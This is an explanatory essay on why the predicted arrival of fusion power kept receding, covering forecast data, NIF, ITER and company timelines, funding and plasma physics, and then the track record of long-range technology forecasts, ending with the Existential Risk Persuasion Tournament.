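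However, neither line's slope is statistically distinguishable from zero (the p-values are 0.21 and 0.17), so the data don't rule out the joke. For commercial plants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly −1.1 to 0.2, which includes both a predicted date that never moves (−1) and one that recedes by a year every year (0). The curves fit better and are statistically significant, but they make no sense outside the period. The demonstration curve, for example, reaches zero in about 1981 as well as in about 2031.

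At least twelve of the 49 figures in the data come from publications that were repeating the old joke about how far away commercial fusion is. A 2006 paper that mentions the fifty-year version is counted as a forecast of fifty years, and so is a 2011 book that aimed to dispel the notion. A chapter that Takeda co-wrote in 2018 adds another figure of 30 years. The researchers argue that the version of the joke people choose to quote reflects how they feel about fusion. This may be partly right, but feelings about fusion are not forecasts of when it will arrive. One 2021 article about companies promising reactors in the 2030s is listed as 19 years, which would be 2040 and appears to be a mistake.

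The early part of the demonstration curve has even less evidence behind it. Only one of the 23 figures predates 2000, and it comes from a 1989 Lawrence Livermore report that put fusion 10 or 20 years away. The claim that fusion was 19.3 years away in 1992 therefore rests almost entirely on that report.

Cleaning up the data strengthens the researchers' case. Without the 1989 report, the slope for demonstration plants goes from −0.25 to −0.57. Without the jokes, the slope for commercial plants goes from −0.43 to about −0.60. The promised date would then recede by about five months a year, compared with seven to nine months in the published version. It's hard to rely much on any of these numbers when removing a single document can double one of them, but in every version the date recedes, and does so more slowly than in the joke.

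The list can also be used to count the forecasts whose dates haven't arrived yet, though it wasn't compiled for that. Without the twelve jokes, it has 37 figures, and only eight of them point to a date before the end of 2026. Three of the eight were minimums, such as "at least 25 years away", which nothing has contradicted. One of these came from a committee under John Holdren, which wrote in 1989 that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and "probably 2030 and beyond". That looks sensible now, although the list records it as 25 to 40 years, with a midpoint around 2021. The other five were wrong or soon will be, including a 2016 article that said commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years off.

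The other 29 figures can't be checked yet. The record since the late 1980s contains few clear failures, mostly because researchers had begun to predict dates that are still in the future. The sample isn't random, and Takeda and colleagues say they couldn't search systematically. The sample also includes no forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s, when Bhabha and Rose made theirs.

### What the experiments achieved

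Plasma performance improved greatly even as the predicted dates for fusion power slipped. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the triple product, fusion's counterpart to a benchmark score, doubled every 1.8 years between 1970 and 2000, a roughly 100,000-fold increase. Growth then nearly stopped. If the trend had continued, according to the review, someone would have built a commercial reactor in about 2005. A forecaster in 1999 who ignored the promises and extrapolated the measured trend would still have been badly wrong.

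The best results of the tokamak era came at the end of that period. In 1997, the European machine JET released 16 megawatts of fusion power while its heating systems put 24 megawatts into the plasma, a gain of 0.67. In Japan, the JT-60 team claimed a gain of 1.25, but the machine ran on deuterium alone, and the team calculated what the same plasma would have released with tritium in it.

NIF took over after that. Its gain rose about five hundredfold in less than twelve years.

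| Date | Gain at NIF |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | 0.008 |
| 2021 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 4.13 |

Headlines called the 2013 result a breakthrough because the fusion reactions released more energy than the *fuel* had absorbed. But very little of the laser energy reached the fuel. The lasers fired 1.8 megajoules and the reactions released 14 kilojoules, which a journalist quoted by Fumento compared to the energy of a baseball at moderate speed. The December 2022 ignition was not a fluke, since NIF had reached ignition ten times by May 2026, according to Tammy Ma, who directs fusion energy research at the laboratory and spoke to Gizmodo.

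NIF's gain doesn't count the electricity the lasers use. Gilinsky (2024), in *What’s fueling the commercial fusion hype?*, complains that the US energy secretary "forgot" this when she announced the 2022 result as a big step towards commercial fusion.

Physicists leave the lasers' electricity use out of the gain because they want to know whether a fuel pellet can release more energy than reaches it, which doesn't depend on how efficient the lasers are. NIF's lasers are very inefficient, partly because the laboratory built them to provide data for nuclear weapons research, where electricity bills don't matter much. Nobody would use the same lasers in a power station. The gain is therefore a fair measure of the physics, but it doesn't show whether fusion can produce electricity, which is what most people want to know.

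In December 2022, the lasers consumed 422 megajoules, of which only about 2 reached the target, an efficiency of half a percent. With those lasers, the gain, or the ratio of fusion energy to the laser energy reaching the target, would have to be about 200 for the fusion energy to equal the electricity consumed. A plant that turned heat into electricity at 40 percent efficiency, as a good steam plant does, would need a gain of about 500 to break even, and the record is 4.13. A laser that was 10 percent efficient would lower the break-even gain from about 500 to 25, which is why engineers who want to build laser fusion plants care so much about better lasers.

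The National Ignition Facility fires its laser between one and three times a day, but a laser fusion power plant would need about ten shots a second, according to Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California. At that rate, the plant would use about 864,000 fuel pellets a day, each of them nearly perfect.

### ITER at the end of 2026

ITER, the large international tokamak in France, has been delayed repeatedly. According to Gilinsky, when the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they planned to finish in 2016 at a cost of $6 billion. Later schedules set the first plasma for 2020, then for 2025, with full fusion operation in 2035. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039.

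In 2006 ITER was due to start in ten years, and in 2024 it was still ten years away, just as in the joke. The comparison is slightly harsh, because the machine due to start in 2034 should be more complete than the one engineers had first planned to switch on, though it is an experiment and will never supply electricity. The cost has also risen. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*).

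ITER is doing well so far against its new schedule. Its vacuum vessel consists of nine sections, and engineers lowered the sixth into place in July 2026, almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). They installed the seventh on November 25 and 26, lifting 1,400 tonnes with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Being early is a change for the project, although it is easier against a two-year-old schedule than against the original one.

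### What the companies promise

Private companies have set earlier dates for fusion power, though their forecasts have a shorter record. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best funded, has already missed one date. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told *Nature* that the SPARC tokamak would be running by the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment under Gilinsky's article. In August 2026 Mumgaard described SPARC as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company's date for its first power plant, in Virginia, has held up better, though only over a short time. In December 2024 the company announced that date as the early 2030s, and IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) reports that Mumgaard gave G20 representatives the same date in September 2026.

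Helion has the earliest date for a power plant. When it signed its contract with Microsoft in 2023, it promised electricity by 2028, and it was still giving that year in September 2026, according to TechSpot. Keeping the same date means that the predicted wait shrinks by one year each year (a slope of −1), as it should. But Helion also missed its 2024 goal of net electricity from its prototype and then replaced that goal with an easier one, so the 2028 date hasn't changed even though the work that was supposed to come before it is behind schedule.

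| Project | Earlier date | Latest date | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITER, start of operation | 2016 | 2034 | Missed; ahead of the new schedule |
| SPARC, start of operation | End of 2025 | "In coming months" (August 2026) | Missed by about a year so far |
| Commonwealth's Virginia plant | Early 2030s | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Helion's prototype, net electricity | 2024 | Replaced by an easier goal | Missed |
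| Helion's plant for Microsoft | 2028 | 2028 | Not yet due |

Others are further behind or have vaguer targets. Canada's General Fusion expects to complete its current experimental programme in 2028. Britain's government-backed STEP plant has a target date of 2040. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced that it wants rules, finance and industrial support for commercial fusion in place by 2034, but Feore points out that this is not a target for generating electricity.

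### The industry's own surveys

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, regularly asks fusion companies when the first fusion plant will deliver power to the grid. In its latest survey, from July 2026, 71 percent of 56 companies expected this "by the 2030s" (World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026)).

Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presents this figure as a sign of growing confidence, since it was a little over two-thirds in the first survey, in 2021. The surveys in between suggest that confidence rose and then fell. In 2023, 88 percent of respondents expected fusion power on the grid in the 2030s or earlier, according to *The Global Fusion Industry*, a presentation by the association's chief executive (Holland, 2024). In 2025, 84 percent did, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to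 funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025).

Part of the fall may come from changes in how the answers were counted and which companies were surveyed. In 2025 the percentages covered only the 45 companies that answered the question. In 2026 the reported 71 percent matches 40 out of all 56 companies, so the association may have counted those that skipped the question as having doubts. New companies also join every year. Still, the end of the 2030s is a fixed date, so a company that keeps to its plans should give the same answer each time. At best, the surveys show that the industry has kept roughly to its date for five years, a better record than ITER's.

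In *The global fusion industry in 2025*, the Fusion Industry Association reports that 31 of 41 companies, or 76 percent, expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035. Yet only 53 percent of respondents thought that *anyone* would have done so by then. The two questions had partly different respondents, which could explain some of the gap. But the companies as a group were inconsistent, because they were more confident that their own plants would deliver power by 2035 than that any plant would.

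Holland wrote in the same report that fusion is no longer a dream that people keep putting off to "20 years from now". Some of the public seems to agree. When Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity, the most common answer was "within 10 years", which 27 percent chose. Takeda, who is more hopeful about fusion than most, told Gizmodo that he worries society is starting to expect it before the industry is ready.

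## Why did the dates for fusion keep slipping?

Many fusion researchers blame a shortage of money. Paz-Soldan writes that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history, and that budgets roughly followed the price of oil, surging in the 1970s and collapsing after prices fell in the 1980s. Others blame the physics of hot plasma, or the engineering a power station still needs once the physics works. Each of these explains a different set of missed dates.

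### What the 1976 plan promised

The funding argument rests largely on the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Because no one could know how much money Congress would provide, the plan described five possible paces for the program and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration plant.

| Pace | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until the plant starts, in 1978 dollars |
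| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of effort | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster was cheaper up to a point, because a slow programme has to pay its laboratories for more years.

The administration chose a slower pace over the aggressive one, according to Rowberg (2000) in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for Congress. Officials then told a congressional committee that a demonstration plant couldn't be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this unacceptable and added money. In 1980 Congress passed an act that made a plant around 2000 a national goal. The act recommended doubling the fusion budget within seven years but didn't provide the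 money, according to *Starpower* (1987), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress. Adjusted for inflation, the budget kept falling.

Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated each year. In 1978 Congress provided $325 million, slightly more than the $303 million the moderate pace required that year but less than the $410 million for the aggressive pace. In 1985 it provided $273 million in 1978 dollars, when the moderate pace required $415 million and the aggressive pace $686 million. From 1978 to 1998, the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, roughly 30 percent of the cost of the aggressive plan.

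The physicist Steven Cowley told the *New Yorker* that the United States had spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger, 2021). The article put that amount at about a billion dollars a year in the money of the time. The planners had said only that at the slowest pace a practical fusion system "might never be built". But Cowley's remark overstates the later budgets, since Congress provided only $250 million in 2000.

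Official forecasters usually said that their dates depended on funding, a condition that critics leave out when they count 2000 and 2025 as broken promises. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it could show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980, assuming adequate funding. An advisory committee, FPAC (1990), proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. According to Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, that plan assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), another panel in 1995 called the 2025 goal reasonable if the necessary funds were available.

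In 1958 Amasa Bishop, who had managed the US fusion programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device within a decade or two, given "ingenuity, hard work, and a sprinkling of good luck".

A forecast that depends on funding can also become an excuse for a missed date, because if the forecaster asks for more than any government is likely to pay, nobody can show that the date was wrong. The 1976 planners worked for the agency that would have received the money, which is a reason to question whether their dates would have held if Congress had paid.

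### Would the money have been enough?

Money wasn't the main problem in the 1950s. When the US programme began in 1951, its managers estimated that about $1 million over three or four years would be enough to learn whether a magnetic field could confine a hot plasma. They got about that much, but confining the plasma was harder than they expected. The staff grew from 8 people in 1952 to more than 200 in 1956, and they still couldn't keep the plasma from escaping.

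The first large machine in the 1976 plan, the tokamak TFTR, also received its funding. Congress expected it to demonstrate breakeven, a gain of one. TFTR started in 1982, about a year late, and set a record for fusion power in 1994, but its gain was only about 0.3.

Laser fusion is another useful test, because the US weapons programme funded it much better than the energy programme funded tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility was due to open in 2003 at a cost of $1 billion. It opened six years late, cost at least $4 billion by Fumento's account, and didn't reach ignition until 2022. Steady funding didn't keep the project on schedule, though it probably allowed the laboratory to keep going until the experiment worked.

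American budget cuts also can't explain why no other country built a fusion plant. The planners estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976. By 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, according to Rowberg, but neither had built a fusion power station.

The planners didn't think that money would guarantee a date. Even at the aggressive pace, they expected the demonstration plant to slip from 1998 to 2005 if tokamak results were disappointing. If the results were poor, they would reassess the whole approach in 1982, and they gave no completion date. More money would very likely have produced the next machines much sooner, but there is little evidence that a plant would have been running in 1998.

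### How the heat escaped

A fusion plasma constantly loses heat. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the energy confinement time, τ, which is the energy stored in the plasma, *W*, divided by the power it loses, *P*:

τ = *W* / *P*

A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and has a confinement time of 3 seconds loses 100 megawatts. If the confinement time turns out to be 0.3 seconds, it loses 1,000 megawatts, and the heating has to replace all of that to keep the plasma hot. An error in predicting the confinement time can therefore greatly reduce the gain.

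In the 1950s, the plasma usually escaped before such steady losses mattered much. In some early devices, an electric current through a column of plasma created the magnetic field that squeezed it. If the column bent slightly, the field became stronger on the inside of the bend and weaker on the outside, which pushed the bend further out until the plasma hit the wall. Every device that researchers tried in that decade had some kind of instability, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The best combination of density and confinement time was about 10,000 times too low for net power, and the temperature was about 100 times too low.

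Progress was slow until 1968, when Soviet physicists announced that their tokamak had achieved roughly tenfold improvements in temperature and confinement over the best earlier results. Many American scientists doubted this, but a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and found that the machine worked even better than the Soviets had claimed.

Tokamaks still lost heat much faster than theory predicted. A charged particle spirals around a magnetic field line, and in the early theory it moved across the field mainly when it collided with another particle. Each collision moved it only slightly, so heat should have escaped slowly. Hotter particles collide less often, so these losses should have become less important as the plasma got hotter. But since the 1980s, measurements on many machines have shown heat spreading through the ions about ten times as fast as collisions could explain,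 and through the electrons about a hundred times as fast (*A quasi-linear gyrokinetic transport model for tokamak plasmas* (2012)).

The cause is turbulence. The centre of the plasma is far hotter than its edge, and this difference drives small eddies that carry hot plasma outwards and cooler plasma inwards, a bit like the churning in a pan of soup on a hot stove. Fluctuations of only about 1 percent are enough to carry away a lot of heat, according to *Magnetic Fluctuations in Gyrokinetic Simulations of Tokamak Scrape-Off Layer Turbulence* (2021). A common estimate of how fast turbulence spreads heat is

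*D* ≈ ρ²*v* / *L*

where ρ is the radius of an ion's spiral, *v* is the ion's typical speed and *L* is the distance over which the plasma thins out. The confinement time is then roughly *a*²/*D*, where *a* is the radius of the plasma. Hotter ions move faster and in wider spirals, so doubling the temperature makes heat spread about 2.8 times as fast. Doubling the size of the machine doubles both *a* and *L*, so the heat takes about eight times as long to escape.

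This is a rough model, but it shows why larger, hotter machines revealed losses that had been hard to see in smaller ones. Turbulence causes a larger share of the losses as the temperature rises, although the benefit of size outweighs this in designs for full reactors (*The theory of gyrokinetic turbulence* (2009)). More heating doesn't solve the problem, because it normally worsens confinement.

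There were pleasant surprises too. In some experiments, when physicists raised the heating power above a certain level, turbulence near the edge of the plasma suddenly weakened and the confinement time roughly doubled. They developed theories to explain this only later.

ITER's designers didn't have a complete theory of turbulence, so they relied on a formula fitted to results from existing tokamaks. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* reports that the formula predicts a confinement time of 3.7 seconds for ITER, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 28 percent. That range reflects the scatter among past experiments. ITER's plasma should get most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, but no tokamak has yet produced such a plasma, so nobody can be sure that the formula will hold.

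The difficulty of the physics explains the missed dates of the 1950s and 1960s well. By the mid-1960s, researchers had realized that they had seriously underestimated how complex the problem was. Physics explains the stagnation after 1997 less well, because tokamak performance stopped improving at about the time laboratories stopped building larger tokamaks, and laboratories had good reason, based on the formulas, to expect that a larger one would do better.

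### What a gain above one leaves unsolved

Experimenters can reach a gain above one in a single laser shot, but a power station has to run for years. Over that time, neutrons weaken the surrounding structure by knocking its atoms out of place, and they make some of the material radioactive. Engineers need an intense source of similar neutrons to find out how long the materials will last. The 1976 planners wanted a reactor for testing materials and components by 1988, but the United States never built it.

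A plant also has to make its own tritium, which exists in nature only in traces. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of it a year. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant can waste almost none. Some neutrons will miss the lithium, so designers add a material such as beryllium or lead, in which one fast neutron can release two. The blanket also has to carry heat to the turbines without leaking tritium, which seeps through many hot metals. An experiment that gets its tritium from elsewhere can reach a high gain without testing any of this.

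Continuous operation is also difficult. South Korea's KSTAR tokamak held a plasma at 100 million degrees Celsius for 48 seconds (Hackaday, 2024). ITER's designers aim for 400 to 600 seconds. During a long run, the walls must withstand intense heat, and atoms knocked loose from them can cool the plasma.

Even a plant that works could be too expensive. Robert Hirsch, who once led the US fusion programme and started the work on the 1976 plan, had concluded by 2015 that tokamak power would "almost certainly be a commercial failure". In *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he roughly estimates the cost by comparing the mass of a fusion reactor's core with that of a fission reactor's. Defenders of tokamaks are more hopeful, but *Commentaries on Criticisms*, a reply to such attacks, still estimates that tokamak electricity would cost about 50 percent more than electricity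 from advanced fission plants. Any estimate for a machine that nobody has built is very uncertain.

These problems have caused few of the missed dates, because no project has got far enough to face all of them. They are mainly a reason to doubt the current dates. Rowberg expected the engineering to be about as hard as the science, and the planners of 1976 would probably have agreed, since only four of the 21 areas in which they wanted progress were physics.

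### When each experiment takes decades

The aggressive version of the 1976 plan required a series of large machines, each of which would test what the next one needed.

| Machine | Planned start | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFTR | 1981 | Started in 1982 |
| Prototype power reactor or ignition test | 1985 | Not built; ITER, the nearest equivalent, is due in 2034 |
| Reactor for testing materials and components | 1988 | Not built |
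| Experimental power reactor | 1991 | Not built |
| Demonstration plant | 1998 | Not built |

The planners allowed four years between TFTR and the next machine. If ITER keeps to its current schedule, the gap will be 52 years.

Each step also costs much more than the one before. Rowberg cites 1999 estimates of under $10 million for a first exploration of a concept, up to $100 million for a test of its basic principle, and $500 million to $3 billion for the machines needed to develop it for energy. An error that shows up only in the largest machine may therefore take decades and billions of dollars to find. Even TFTR didn't reach its record power until 19 years after Congress authorized it in 1975.

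Researchers can save time by starting the next machine before the current one has produced results, but they risk building the wrong thing. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California were working on a large "magnetic mirror", a rival to the tokamak, when they thought of a way to improve it. In 1979 they proposed to more than triple the machine's size before a smaller experiment had tested the idea, and they planned to correct any mistakes during construction. In the 1980s, the Department of Energy shut down a large mirror facility because its budget had stopped growing.

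The effects of money and physics are hard to separate. Because of turbulence, the machines had to be large and therefore expensive, which left the programme dependent on a few decisions in Congress. The delays then made it harder to get money. In 1984 a House committee expressed concern that the Department of Energy was now putting practical fusion 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the prospect of such a long wait was a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates and began to reduce its support. *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program* (Merriman, 2015) compared forecasts, plans and budgets and also found both technical and economic causes.

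Until about 1970, the dates slipped mainly because nobody understood the physics well enough to predict when fusion would work. From the 1980s, the shortage of money probably mattered more, since it stopped the United States from building the machines that would have revealed the next problems.

### What has changed, according to the companies

Private fusion companies say they can avoid this trap with smaller machines. Their best argument is that superconducting magnets have become much stronger. In a stronger field, ions move in tighter spirals. Under the rough model of turbulence above, doubling the field makes heat spread a quarter as fast, so a machine can hold its heat without being as large as ITER. A smaller machine should also be quicker to build and cheaper to correct. Commonwealth's SPARC is about a year late so far, a much shorter delay than ITER's.

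Columbia Engineering, where Paz-Soldan works, also credits advances in AI and materials science with helping to solve many of the hardest problems or bring solutions within sight. Paz-Soldan adds that US regulators will not treat fusion plants like fission reactors, and that a federal programme now pays companies only when they reach agreed technical targets. Private investment has grown too, but the $14.2 billion the whole industry has raised since 2021 is split among dozens of companies and is far less than the aggressive plan of 1976 would have cost, which was about $38 billion in 2000 dollars.

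Lockheed Martin had earlier announced a small reactor that might fit in a shipping container. The MIT physicist Ian Hutchinson called the proposal "purely speculative" and objected that researchers had long studied its method of confinement without success. Commonwealth has a stronger case because it is using the tokamak, which physicists understand far better. *The Star that Never Rises*, by the pseudonymous critic needsofthemany98, argues that ARC, the company's power plant design, still depends on a chain of assumptions that nobody has tested at scale.

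Smaller machines also make one of the engineering problems worse. Halving a reactor's dimensions without reducing its power cuts its wall area to a quarter, so each square metre receives four times as many neutrons. Better simulations can help with choosing materials, but engineers still have to test them under those conditions. SPARC should show fairly soon whether strong magnets confine heat as well as its designers expect. It won't generate electricity, so even if it succeeds completely, much of the engineering will still have to be done for ARC.

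## Are forecasts of other technologies also too optimistic?

Fusion may be an unusually hard technology, so we can't tell from its missed dates whether forecasters are too optimistic in general. Famous mistakes are a poor sample, whether they are about fusion or other technologies. A few researchers have instead scored every forecast they could from whole books or archives of old forecasts. The larger studies found hit rates from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined a hit.

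### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate every item from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the prediction had come true, a 3 that it hadn't yet, and a 4 or 5 that it was wrong or absurd. Items with an average of 2 or lower counted as right. About 45 percent of the items met that threshold, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016).

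The experts gave their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. The economist John Kay adds that we have no undersea colonies, don't light cities with artificial moons, and wear much the same fabrics as before. He explains that someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far too much progress. The same method would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

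Albright found that about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields. Computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment with computers, which helped keep the trend going.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser rejects the charitable reading, that they meant something weaker, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have put the hundred more likely innovations above 83 percent. Someone who gives a 90 percent probability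 to each of a hundred events, of which 45 happen, gets an average Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving each event 50 percent.

The hit rate itself is less clearly bad. The futurist Andy Hines went through the list again and counted 49 percent as right and another 25 percent as close. The list also leaves out any innovation Kahn and Wiener didn't foresee, so every miss on it looks like optimism.

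### Do forecasts miss early or late?

To tell whether a forecast was too early or too late, researchers need both a predicted date and an actual one. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 technology forecasts that each had a definite event and a time frame. New Space Economy (2026) gives "robotics will become more important" as an example of a forecast that can't be tested this way, since almost anything that happened later would confirm it.

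A forecast counted as successful if it missed the actual date by no more than 30 percent of the time it looked ahead, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14 percent of the longer ones. The forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

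One of the researchers followed up with *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which collected 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Of these, 435 could be checked, and 35 percent succeeded under the same 30 percent rule. The success rate was 37 percent for the 128 forecasts about technology and 18 percent for those about the economy. Forecasters who extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who relied on expert opinion. Again, the forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too early or too late.

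That even split covers only technologies that eventually arrived, so it leaves out the worst failures. Mullins calculated the error in years by subtracting the predicted date of an event from its actual date. Human hibernation has not happened, so a forecast of it counts as a failure but is left out of the average error. Forecasts of this kind were all too early, and including them would tip the balance towards optimism.

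The two studies also found different success rates for long-range forecasts, 14 and 35 percent under the same rule. The choice of documents probably explains most of the difference, because accuracy can vary widely between reports. In the second study, 19 of the 28 forecasts in one NASA report were correct, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 report that relied mostly on expert opinion.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the second study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn little from old forecasts, because most are vague, few come with a stated confidence, and nobody recorded how hard they seemed at the time. As an example of vagueness, one forecaster in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is hard to say even now what would have made that true.

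### Soldiers and science fiction writers

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got the best result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources, one of them a war novel, and had four to ten senior Army scientists score each forecast from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76.

Their rule was much more lenient than the one Fye and colleagues used. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even as an experiment. A forecast still counted if the technology arrived ten years early. They had good reason not to require wide deployment, since armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. But this means the study scored forecasts on capability, while many of the promises people remember were about deployment.

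Forecasts about information technology did better here too. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at a visible target, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study of predictions by people who were neither soldiers nor professional forecasters. The research group Arb scored the predictions in about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose the three because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and its percentages exclude unclear cases.

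| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected that factories powered by cheap fusion would extract metals from seawater, perhaps before 2000.

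All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would change the economy or culture. The samples are small (Asimov's 73 percent is 11 out of 15), and they are weak evidence about timing because most of the predictions had no date. Arb assigned those the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He also argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and that argument would be weaker if long-range forecasts were worthless. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group, from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and found that Patrick Dixon was right 10 percent of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Luu thinks they applied one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously examined their earlier mistakes.

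Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores his predictions. An article that Luu quotes puts it at 86 percent. An assessment that Karnofsky cites found about as many true as false predictions for 2009, but almost three false predictions for every true one for 2019. Some of the difference arises because the scorers used different lists of predictions, but Luu got 7 percent from the same list that the 86 percent article cited.

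Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is easier to check. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade, which would in effect remove the limit on life expectancy. By Luu's figures, the real rise was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. In 2016 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would reach this rate of increase by 2029. His date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, or 1.2 years for each year that passed.

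### The same forecasters, two opposite mistakes

All these studies look back at forecasts that someone else chose to make. In a tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

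The first four rows of the table give the average probability that each group assigned to the results AI later achieved. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The last two rows give median forecasts for 2024.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Gold-level result in July 2025 |
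| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Reached |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Reached |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Reached |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress and overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture. Their carbon capture forecast was 32 times too high. General optimism or pessimism about technology wouldn't explain both mistakes.

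The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in every row of the table. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The four AI results are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which probably affects all four.

The institute also surveyed members of the public, who according to Bridget Williams were college graduates, mostly from the United States and Britain. Their accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. They may well have been better at forecasting than the public as a whole, since they were educated and willing to take a long survey.

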